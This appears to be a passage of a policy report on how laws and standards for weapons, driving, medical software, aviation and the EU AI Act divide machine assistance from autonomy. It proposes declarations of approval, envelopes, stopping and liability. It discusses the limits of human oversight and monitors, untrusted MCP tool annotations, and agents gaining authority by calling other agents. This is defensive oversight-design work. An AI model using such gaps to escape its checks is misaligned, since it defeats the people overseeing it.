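Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend non-AI safety functions around AI equipment in infrastructure such as power grids. They would let a machine balance electrical loads within milliseconds, because people are too slow, but only with predefined constraints and a fallback. They would require a person's approval before a machine restores service after a failure. They also warn that serious crises often fall outside what the designers imagined, which is a problem for monitors as well as for AI, because a monitor checks only the quantities that somebody chose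 to measure.

### Is slow approval better than fast action in the wrong envelope?

Approving each action individually catches more isolated mistakes than reviewing a sample afterwards, as long as the reviewer pays attention. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them wrong. A doctor who reviews all 1,000 and catches half of the errors stops five before they reach a patient. A doctor who reviews a 10% sample afterwards will see one of the errors on average, and by then the patient already has the medicine.

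Sampling catches more errors only if:

share sampled × share caught in the sample > share caught by approving everything

A reviewer who audits a 10% sample and catches 90% of the errors in it catches 9% of all errors. Approving each action would have to work very badly to catch fewer, but sometimes it does. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts rejected only about 5% of the dangerous commands. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, auditing samples from a well-designed envelope will catch more errors than approving each action. Nobody has tested this prediction directly, and the advantage would be worth much less for actions that can't be undone.

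A wrong envelope causes a different sort of damage, because it allows the same mistake again and again:

harm before anyone stops it = actions per day × days until someone stops it × harm per action

In a hypothetical case, an acne service's list includes a cream that pregnant patients shouldn't use, and its questionnaire has no question about pregnancy. Every prescription is within the envelope, so no cap or monitor blocks it. If reviewers check a 10% sample of cases, 29 affected patients would have to receive the cream before there was a 95% chance that a reviewer had seen even one of their cases. The reviewer would then have to notice the missing question. A doctor approving each case would review the first affected patient's answers, but they would come from the same questionnaire, so the doctor might well miss the problem too.

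With an insulin pump, too, approving each dose may not catch an error in the envelope. If a clinician enters a correction factor of 15 for someone whose true factor is 30, the pump in the earlier example calculates 3.6 units instead of 1.8, which is still under the cap of 6 units. Asking the user to approve the dose would help only if the user calculated it independently, because the pump's arithmetic would be correct for the factor it was given.

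When actions are small, frequent and correctable, it is usually better to approve a narrow range of them in advance and have people check that range instead of approving each action. When actions are rare and have lasting effects, waiting for approval does little harm, and individual approval is worthwhile. Many functions involve both kinds of action, so designers can require individual approval only outside the pre-approved range. For example, an infusion pump can make small corrections itself but need a nurse's approval for large ones. The small corrections then also need a limit on their combined size.

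Advance approvals also go out of date. Utah's permissions last 12 months, after which somebody has to decide whether to renew them. The settings in a child's insulin pump have no expiry date, and a correction factor that was right when the child was seven may be badly wrong when the child is twelve.

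## Where do laws and standards draw the line, and who answers on each side?

Laws and standards for weapons, cars, medical software, aircraft and AI draw different lines between machines that assist a person and machines that need stricter rules. None of these lines exactly matches the one in the four-step test. Some depend on who chooses the action, others on who has to keep watching, and the line in the European Union's AI Act depends mainly on what the software is for. In some regimes, crossing the line only adds a safety review, while under the UK's law on self-driving cars it changes who can be prosecuted.

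### Weapons: who selects the target?

US military policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an update of the directive first issued in 2012, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

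The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role rather than on the technological sophistication that some other definitions of autonomy require. A missile that tracks a target and steers itself into it is still semi-autonomous if a person chose that target. Its software may also find possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and decide when to fire. A much older and simpler weapon can count as autonomous. The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s.

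The directive classes a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can stop it, and calls this type "operator-supervised". It therefore draws the line between weapons that need an operator's approval to act and weapons that an operator can only veto. This is also the difference between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Selecting a group of targets gives the machine more freedom than selecting one. If an operator selects a formation of eight tanks and the missile picks which one to hit, the missile makes part of the choice within limits the operator set. The directive restricts this freedom by requiring a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, so "any tank of this model" would be too broad.

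Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the definition doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the search area could exceed 300 square kilometres and contain tanks that nobody selected.

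The two definitions also overlap. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets itself but isn't permitted to do so fits both definitions. Anduril's Altius drones may be an example. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to engage. Just Security concludes that a weapon's status depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its technical capacity. That reading is reasonable, but it means a change of procedure could make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous without any change to its software. To prevent this, the directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in ways that would require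 senior approval unless they have it.

#### What the classification changes

US policy allows autonomous weapons but requires most of them to pass an extra review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for further input. In this report's terms, the weapon needs an envelope and a fallback. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review.

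Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets. The second exemption makes sense for a ship facing a volley of missiles, because its crew may not have time to approve each interception. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, though the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

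Weapons on both sides of the line must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. The US government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible, which is useful because a missile defence system and a drone hunting vehicles in a town need different kinds of supervision. But the flexibility also makes the duty hard to enforce, because an investigator can find out whether an operator selected a target but has no fixed standard for deciding whether the operator's judgment was sufficient.

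The directive does not cover mines, although a mine explodes without anyone's approval. It also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. A system can therefore act without human approval and still fall outside the directive.

However a weapon is classified, anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must follow the law of war and take appropriate care. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and its review process exists for weapons that can select and attack targets without one, although the same official said that a human had always been in the loop under the directive.

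An opinion article from the Modern War Institute at West Point says the difficulty with this arrangement is that if a weapon finishes an action before anyone can intervene, the commander answers for a decision they didn't make. The commander is still responsible for deciding to use the weapon, but how much responsibility is fair depends on whether they could have foreseen what it would do within its limits.

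#### The order to update the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so it is worth checking that the 2023 text is still in force before relying on it. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to make that notice public.

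The memorandum also covers revision authority, directing agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This aims to prevent military AI from receiving the kind of remote update that the infusion pump's manufacturer could install without asking the hospital. The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

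#### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should extend the definition to software. A program that combines sensor data, assigns targets and sends drones to attack them may make the important decisions, while each drone only flies where the program directs it. The paper's definition of an autonomous weapon would cover any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

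The directive already covers part of this case. It defines an operator as a person, so if software picks the target, no operator has selected it. The program and the drone together would then be autonomous even if the drone alone would not. It is less certain whether the program itself would need to go through the review, because the directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems. This matters because one targeting program could command many types of drone, and a single update could change how all of them choose targets.

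The proposal could also be too broad. CSIS writes that it would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. A loose reading might include a program that only summarises intelligence or schedules fuel deliveries. Keeping the requirement that the software can select and engage targets without a person would avoid this.

Even the narrower version would leave out software that recommends targets for people to approve, though such software can have a lot of influence. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams can review targets at once, so the figure doesn't show that anyone approved them carelessly. But under a definition based on who formally selects the target, careless approval would count the same as careful approval. The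 Senate's defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

### Driving: who has to watch the road?

SAE's standard J3016 sorts driving features by who drives and who takes over if something goes wrong. Driving here includes watching the road and responding to it, as well as steering, braking and accelerating.

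At level 1, the feature either steers or controls the speed, and at level 2 it does both. The driver must watch the road at both levels. At level 3, the system does all of the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At level 4, the system can also provide its own fallback, for example by pulling over and stopping. Level 3 and 4 features work only within their operational design domain, such as motorways in dry weather. A level 5 feature has no such limits and can drive wherever a competent human could.

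The main dividing line is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 feature can steer for hours without anyone approving its movements, so it acts by itself under the four-step test. J3016 still counts the human as the driver because they must supervise. The standard divides features by who must monitor the road, so a level 2 feature stays at level 2 even if the driver stops watching.

J3016 is a technical vocabulary and doesn't allocate liability. Courts and juries do that under local law, and a low automation level doesn't necessarily put all the blame on the driver. In August 2025, a Florida jury considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver was using Autopilot, a level 2 system. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The victims' lawyers argued that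 Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and oversold what it could do.

#### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar distinction for Great Britain. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that steers itself but needs a driver to watch it therefore doesn't qualify.

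The new liability rules apply only to vehicles the government has authorised. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the Act ties the safety standard to careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Authorisation changes who answers for the driving. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no driving offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. The regulator can fine the company, restrict the vehicle's authorisation or require changes. Companies and some of their managers can also be prosecuted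 for withholding safety information or giving information that is false. A vehicle with no user-in-charge, such as a driverless taxi, must have a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as making sure that the car is insured. The most important is to take over when the car issues a transition demand, which gives them a set period to respond. If the period is ten seconds and the car runs a red light in the fourth second, the user isn't liable for the offence, even if they haven't yet put their hands on the wheel. If they ignore the demand until the period runs out, their immunity ends and the law treats them as the driver again.

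Under a separate 2018 Act, if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims without waiting for the companies to settle who was at fault. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

Much of this is still untested. In 2025 the government set a target of fully implementing the 2024 Act in the second half of 2027. The hardest cases will probably involve transition demands, because a person who has spent an hour reading may need longer to understand the traffic than to grab the wheel. If regulators approve a transition period that is too short, users will regain legal responsibility before they can drive safely.

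### Medicine: can the clinician check the reasoning?

In the United States, some clinical software counts as a medical device and some doesn't. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns in sensor data.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
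3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The fourth is the most important for authority. Suppose a program recommends a lower drug dose because a patient's kidneys are working poorly. If it shows the kidney test result and the dosing guideline, a doctor can check the recommendation against them, and may notice that the test is two months old. If it displays only "reduce the dose by half", the doctor has to trust it or work out the dose independently. The FDA therefore expects developers to explain the software's inputs, logic and limitations, and how well it performed in testing.

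Software that warns of an emergency may also fail the fourth condition, however good its explanation, because the clinician has to act before reading it.

The main change in 2026 is that the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, the FDA generally expected exempt software to offer options, and it treated a specific directive as a device function. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, exempt software can now move from level 3, a short list, to level 4, a single suggestion. The FDA used enforcement discretion and left the law unchanged, so later FDA leadership could reverse the policy.

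The FDA regulates some decision-support software as a medical device and exempts some from device regulation. A program that looks for tumours in scans is a device because it analyses images, even if a radiologist decides what every scan shows. The infusion-pump software in the earlier example would probably be a device too, because it follows a series of blood-pressure readings, even though a clinician has to approve each change. An AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician's decision can't use the exemption, because it isn't making a recommendation to a professional.

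A weakness of the fourth condition is that it requires only that clinicians be able to review the reasoning, not that they do so. Wrong advice misled even the specially trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. Language models can also write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how they reached their answer, so a doctor who checks the explanation and finds no fault may not have checked the actual basis for the recommendation.

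If software is a device, its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it, and must maintain a quality system and report serious injuries and malfunctions. The FDA scrutinizes riskier devices more closely. If the software isn't a device, its maker has none of these duties to the FDA.

Under either classification, the clinician can face a malpractice claim under state law if a patient is harmed. The patient may also be able to sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocks many such claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Stricter regulation of a product can therefore leave an injured patient with fewer claims against the company and more reason to sue the doctor or hospital.

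### Aviation: how much authority does the crew keep?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority its human user retains. The scheme has three levels, each with two parts, and EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes it most fully.

At level 1A, the AI helps to collect or analyse information, and at 1B it helps the user to choose an action. The user has full authority at both. At 2A, the AI also carries out actions under the user's direction. At 2B, it makes some decisions and carries them out while the user supervises, so the user has only partial authority. At 3A, the AI decides and acts alone, but a person can override it if alerted. At 3B, nobody can override it. EASA's earlier AI roadmap suggests that a 3B system might be needed if human oversight were lost, for example if a pilot became unconscious.

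Levels 1A and 1B are decision support under the four-step test. Level 2A could be decision support or autonomous action, because "direction" might mean approving each manoeuvre or assigning a whole task. From 2B upwards the system acts by itself, although EASA describes 2B as human and machine working as a team. An engineer therefore can't tell from the number 2 alone whether someone approves each action.

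Developers have to produce more evidence for higher levels. For teaming between a human and a machine, for instance, they also have to show that the two can share tasks and understand each other's intentions. The concept paper gives detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2. EASA's first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, proposed in November 2025, also stop at level 2, so level 3 does not yet have detailed requirements.

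The concept paper's scheme would not have helped with the 737 MAX. The paper covers machine learning, whereas MCAS followed a rule that engineers wrote by hand, so MCAS would have had no level. Ordinary certification rules cover such functions, and the weaknesses in Boeing's assessment of MCAS arose under those rules.

EASA's levels don't transfer liability. Under international rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible for the operation of the aircraft, whether or not they are handling the controls. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline can't avoid liability for a passenger's death or injury in an accident by proving that it wasn't negligent, up to a limit of 151,880 special drawing rights (a little over $200,000). Above that limit, the airline can avoid liability by proving that it wasn't at fault or that somebody else was solely to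 blame. Liability up to the limit is the same whether a pilot or a computer made the mistake.

### The EU AI Act: does the system influence the decision?

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can qualify either as a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, or by having a use on a separate list, which includes hiring, credit scoring and managing the safety of electricity supplies.

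Neither route depends on whether the system acts alone. Article 6(3) comes closest to a test of authority. It exempts a system with a listed use if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. The exemption covers four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
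- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment or influencing it without proper review;
- preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A program that converts job applications into a standard format could be exempt, but one that ranks applicants could not, even if a recruiter reads the list and makes every decision. Ranking people by their personal characteristics involves profiling, and the Act classifies as high-risk any listed system that profiles people. Under Article 6(3), as in the SCHUFA judgment, a system's influence therefore matters as well as its formal power to decide. No other provision in these regimes addresses influence so directly.

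The provider first decides for itself whether its system is exempt. If it decides that it is, it must document its reasons and show them to regulators on request. Providers have an incentive to describe their products as preparatory, and "materially influencing" has no numerical threshold. Measuring how decisions change when people use the software, as in the earlier grid example, would give regulators better evidence than the provider's description. The exemption isn't available for safety components of regulated products, so AI in a medical device can be high-risk even if it only advises a doctor.

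#### What human oversight means under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may do little to prevent it, judging by the trained doctors who followed wrong advice.

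Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. An insulin pump's software could satisfy it if the user can see what the pump is doing and stop it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The second check is useful only if neither person sees the other's answer before giving their own.

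Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty helps protect the people doing the oversight. If a company gives a clerk 400 cases a day and no power to reject the software's answer, the company may have broken the law even though the clerk approved every case. Fines for breaching the duties of providers and deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

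These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the Council agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the agreed date is 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. For cars and civil aircraft, it works mostly through the laws that already govern those industries.

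The AI Act sets duties and fines but doesn't decide who compensates an injured person. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposal on liability for AI. The revised Product Liability Directive partly fills the gap. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A person injured by defective software can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer may also be liable for a defect it introduces later through an update, which places liability on the party with authority to revise the software.

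### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for an outcome they had little control over, which protects the system. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light went out when the valve received the signal to close, so operators thought it had closed. They made serious mistakes afterwards, but the panel's designers had given them misleading information about the fact they most needed. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' errors.

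Criminal law can produce the same result. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at a phone. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

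The safety driver was partly at fault, which is consistent with Elish's idea. The driver's job was to watch the road, and an attentive driver might have prevented the death. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention during hours of uneventful driving, when attention tends to fail. US accident investigators criticised the company's supervision of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. Elish's crumple zone is the mismatch between how Uber and the driver shared control and how they shared the blame. This mismatch breaks Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed authority.

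Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents, so it shows how this can happen but not how often. A reasonable objection is that some operators would pay less attention if they could always blame the machine. The UK Act deals with this by not requiring the person to pay attention while the car drives itself, then giving them a specific duty when the car signals them to take over. That is fairer than requiring someone to monitor a reliable machine for hours and prosecuting them for looking away once.

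Of these regimes, the UK Act does the most to avoid a moral crumple zone, because the company answers for the driving and the insurer pays the victims, but this applies only to authorised vehicles. A driver using a level 2 feature is still responsible for watching the road, and the risk of a moral crumple zone returns when a transition demand ends. The EU AI Act gives some protection by making the employer responsible for the overseer's training, workload and power to refuse, but it can't stop a national court from blaming the overseer. The Montreal Convention protects passengers' compensation from disputes about the crew, but it doesn't protect a pilot's reputation or licence.

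The FDA's test gives clinicians a better chance of catching an error if they have time to review the software's reasoning. Without that time, the test can make their position worse, because the manufacturer can still point out that they were able to review it. The US weapons directive offers the least protection. Its senior reviews record who approved the weapon's design, but operators and commanders remain responsible for each use, even if the weapon selected the target.

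| Regime | What moves a function across the line | What changes | Who answers afterwards | Does it avoid a moral crumple zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The weapon, not an operator, selects the target | Senior review before development and before fielding, with exemptions | Operators and commanders, on both sides of the line | No |
| SAE J3016 | The system does all of the driving, including watching the road | The feature's level, from 2 to 3 or higher | Local law decides | Doesn't address it |
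| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Equipment controls an authorised vehicle and nobody has to monitor it | The user gains immunity from driving offences | The self-driving entity or licensed operator; the insurer pays victims first | Largely, except after a missed transition demand |
| FDA guidance on decision support | The clinician can't independently review the basis for the advice, or the software fails another condition | The software becomes a medical device | The clinician, and sometimes the manufacturer | Only if the clinician has time to check |
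| EASA's AI levels | The user keeps less authority over decisions and actions | The developer must produce more evidence | The pilot in command for the flight; the airline for passengers' claims | For compensation, but not for blame |
| EU AI Act | The system has a high-risk use and materially influences decisions, or is a safety component of a regulated product | Duties on design, documentation and human oversight | The provider and the deployer, for their own duties | Partly, by putting duties on the employer |

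## What should each capability declare?

Each capability should declare what action it can cause, who has to approve that action, what happens if nobody responds, and how people can stop it. Labels such as "semi-autonomous" or "level 2" can't replace these details, because they mean different things in weapons policy, driving and aviation, and some cover several arrangements.

Most documents that accompany AI systems describe the system itself. A model card covers a model's training data, test results and known weaknesses, and a system card covers an application that uses the model. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, argues that such documents explain what a system can do but not what an organisation has authorised it to do in a particular job. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, recommends that each automated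 function come with a statement of where and under what conditions it works, how uncertain it is, how it can fail, how it hands over control, who can override it and who supervises it. That list would fit on one page, but it omits who approves an action beforehand.

### What existing proposals record, and who checks them

The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP) has seven sections: the agent's identity and scope, its operating context, its authority, the controls that enforce its limits, the evidence for releasing it, a log of incidents and changes, and the sign-offs. Each profile covers one deployment in one workflow, so the same agent can have several profiles.

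The authority section sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. In a hospital pharmacy, for example, an agent might be free to check stock, need approval to place orders, and be barred from ordering controlled drugs. Actions with serious consequences also go into a register, which records why each one matters, whether people can reverse it, who approves it and where problems are escalated. The register doesn't specifically record whether an action goes ahead if the approver never answers.

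The profile's strictest requirements concern controls. Engineers have to connect every limit to a technical barrier and test that people can pause the agent, revoke its access and undo its work. No critical limit may depend solely on another AI's supervision. But the organisation that wants to use the agent writes the profile with the developers, and its own managers approve it. The playbook doesn't require anyone outside the organisation to check the profile.

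In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet uses two experiments by the startup Andon Labs to argue for these profiles. Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of prices, stock and hiring at a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match its own menu. Duet blames unclear boundaries and too little oversight. A profile that capped the agent's spending could have limited the loss, but it wouldn't have made the agent better at choosing ingredients.

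If one agent calls on another, the playbook limits the called agent to the actions that both have permission to take:

called agent's permitted actions = A₁ ∩ A₂

Here A₁ is the set of actions in the first agent's profile and A₂ is the set in the called agent's profile. If the first may read records and book appointments, and the second may book appointments and order blood tests, then the second can do nothing but book appointments while it works for the first. The first can still read records. Without this limit, an agent could gain authority by asking a more powerful one for help.

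In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, issue autonomy certificates. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case" with evidence that the agent never acts above a particular level of autonomy. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate for that level. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate before working with the agent.

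The certificate has the best checking arrangement of these proposals but contains the least information. It gives a maximum level for a given agent and environment, and the levels describe the user's role. A plant manager reading a certificate at the "approver" level would learn that the agent asks before some consequential actions, but not which actions or how far the agent can open a valve.

In medicine, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose an "automation scope of practice", by analogy with the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. A hospital would divide its work into small tasks and give each one a tier:

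- Tier 0 tasks, such as choosing a treatment or a chemotherapy dose, stay with a physician, and the AI may provide only information or options.
- Tier 1 tasks are easy to check, such as summarising test results.
- Tier 2 tasks, such as flagging a dangerous combination of drugs, need a physician's review before anyone acts on the output.
- Tier 3 tasks, such as scheduling follow-up appointments, can proceed under rules that the hospital has set in advance.

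A task moves to a stricter tier if the patient becomes unstable, the data are incomplete or a mistake would be hard to reverse. A hospital committee would approve each use and oversee the monitoring. The proposed framework is built from existing research, and its authors haven't tested it in a hospital.

Liu and Liu, who also worked on that framework, adapt the scope of practice in their A0 to A4 gradient and add an "autonomy safety case". *Artificial intelligence in health care* defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use in a defined environment. The developers write it, and writing it can expose unstated assumptions. An autonomy safety case applies the same method to authority by connecting each permission to evidence from the actual deployment and stating the remaining risks.

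For machines that touch or move patients, Liu and Liu add the reliability of the machine's perception, the limits on its movement, and records good enough to reconstruct an accident. They also want humans to have control at a point when intervening can still change the outcome. In their example of a machine that repositions a patient in bed, the hospital must restrict the machine, redesign it or refuse to authorise it if it fails the recovery criteria.

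The simplest declarations already in wide use are the tool annotations of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools such as databases and calendars. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four yes-or-no hints that a tool's author can provide:

- whether the tool only reads information;
- whether its changes can be destructive;
- whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe;
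- whether it deals with outside parties.

If a tool has no hints, the standard assumes the worst case for all four. A tool that deletes files could still carry a hint that it only reads them, and the hint would not stop the deletion. The July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore requires client software to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The project answers that hints can improve a display or contribute to a decision, but guarantees have to come from something like network controls.

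Utah may require hospitals by law to answer six questions in writing about every AI tool they run. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state's AI office published on 24 November 2026 for the next legislative session. Each hospital would have to state the tool's version, which of three classes it belongs to, which patients it covers, who may act on its output and must review it, who is told about a failure, and who is legally responsible. The state could enforce this through the hospital's licence. The draft has no bill number yet and may change.

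| Proposal | What it records | Who issues it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum's profile | Permissions, approvals, controls, evidence and owners for one deployment | The organisation using the agent | Its own managers and risk staff |
| Autonomy certificate | The highest level of autonomy for one agent in one environment | An outside body | The same body, using private tests |
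| Automation scope of practice, with a safety case | The AI's permitted role in each clinical task, and the evidence for it | The hospital and the developers | A hospital committee |
| MCP tool annotations | Four hints about what a tool does | The tool's author | Nobody, unless the client's developer arranges it |
| Utah's draft | Six answers about each clinical AI tool | The hospital | The state, through the hospital's licence |

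### Eleven fields for every declaration

The fields below draw on these proposals and on the failures and tests described so far. The combination is original to this report, and no regulator or company has adopted it.

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Action | The change in the world, with a before and an after |
| Relationship claimed | Decision support, automation or autonomous action |
| Approval | Who approves, and whether they approve each instance or a class in advance |
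| No response | What happens if nobody answers, and after how long |
| Envelope | The permitted range and conditions, and whether a barrier enforces each limit |
| Input failures | Which false or missing inputs the function can detect, and which it can't |
| Fallback | What the system does when it fails or leaves its envelope, and who takes over |
| Stopping | Who can stop it, how, how fast, and what continues afterwards |
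| Revision | Who can change the rule, target, limits or software |
| Records | What the system logs, and who can read it |
| Who answers | The people or organisations responsible for the design, the deployment and each use |

A declaration should cover one function and one class of cases. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that a medical AI act on its own for some patients and only support a clinician for others, according to defined criteria. A single declaration for that product would be wrong for at least some patients, but two would work if they included the criteria for deciding which patients fall under each.

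The "no response" field shows whether a person must approve an action or can only veto it, and a supplier can't fill it in with a general phrase such as "human in the loop". Utah's draft makes the same distinction by not counting a review as meaningful if the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. It also excludes spot checks, checks made after the patient has the result, confirmation that the software ran, and review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the case.

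The last field, "who answers", should reflect who has practical control as well as job titles. For AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output, Utah's draft would let patients bring malpractice claims against whoever controls the system, including the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure, constrain or disable it. A hospital that sets the AI's limits might count as a controller, but the draft is unclear on this.

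### What each arrangement should add

**Decision support** should declare what it leaves out, such as options it filtered out, facts it never receives and patients unlike those in its tests. It should also declare how long a competent person needs to check its advice, because this limits how many cases that person can review. If checking takes four minutes, one doctor can review at most 15 cases an hour. If a hospital plans for 40, at least 25 will not be fully checked.

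The supplier should also state how often the advice is wrong, because disclosing this can affect who gets blamed. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but this fell to 48.8% among those who learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The participants were reacting to a written case rather than giving verdicts in court, but the results suggest that hiding a high error rate could hurt the doctor as well as the patient.

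Hospitals may soon find this information harder to get. On 28 December 2026, a US federal rule will end the requirement that certified health-record systems disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain that information before using a tool.

**Automation** should state its rule, the sensors it depends on, and the largest effect it can have in one activation and in total. The total matters because a small permitted action can repeat, as MCAS did. For a continuous action such as heating:

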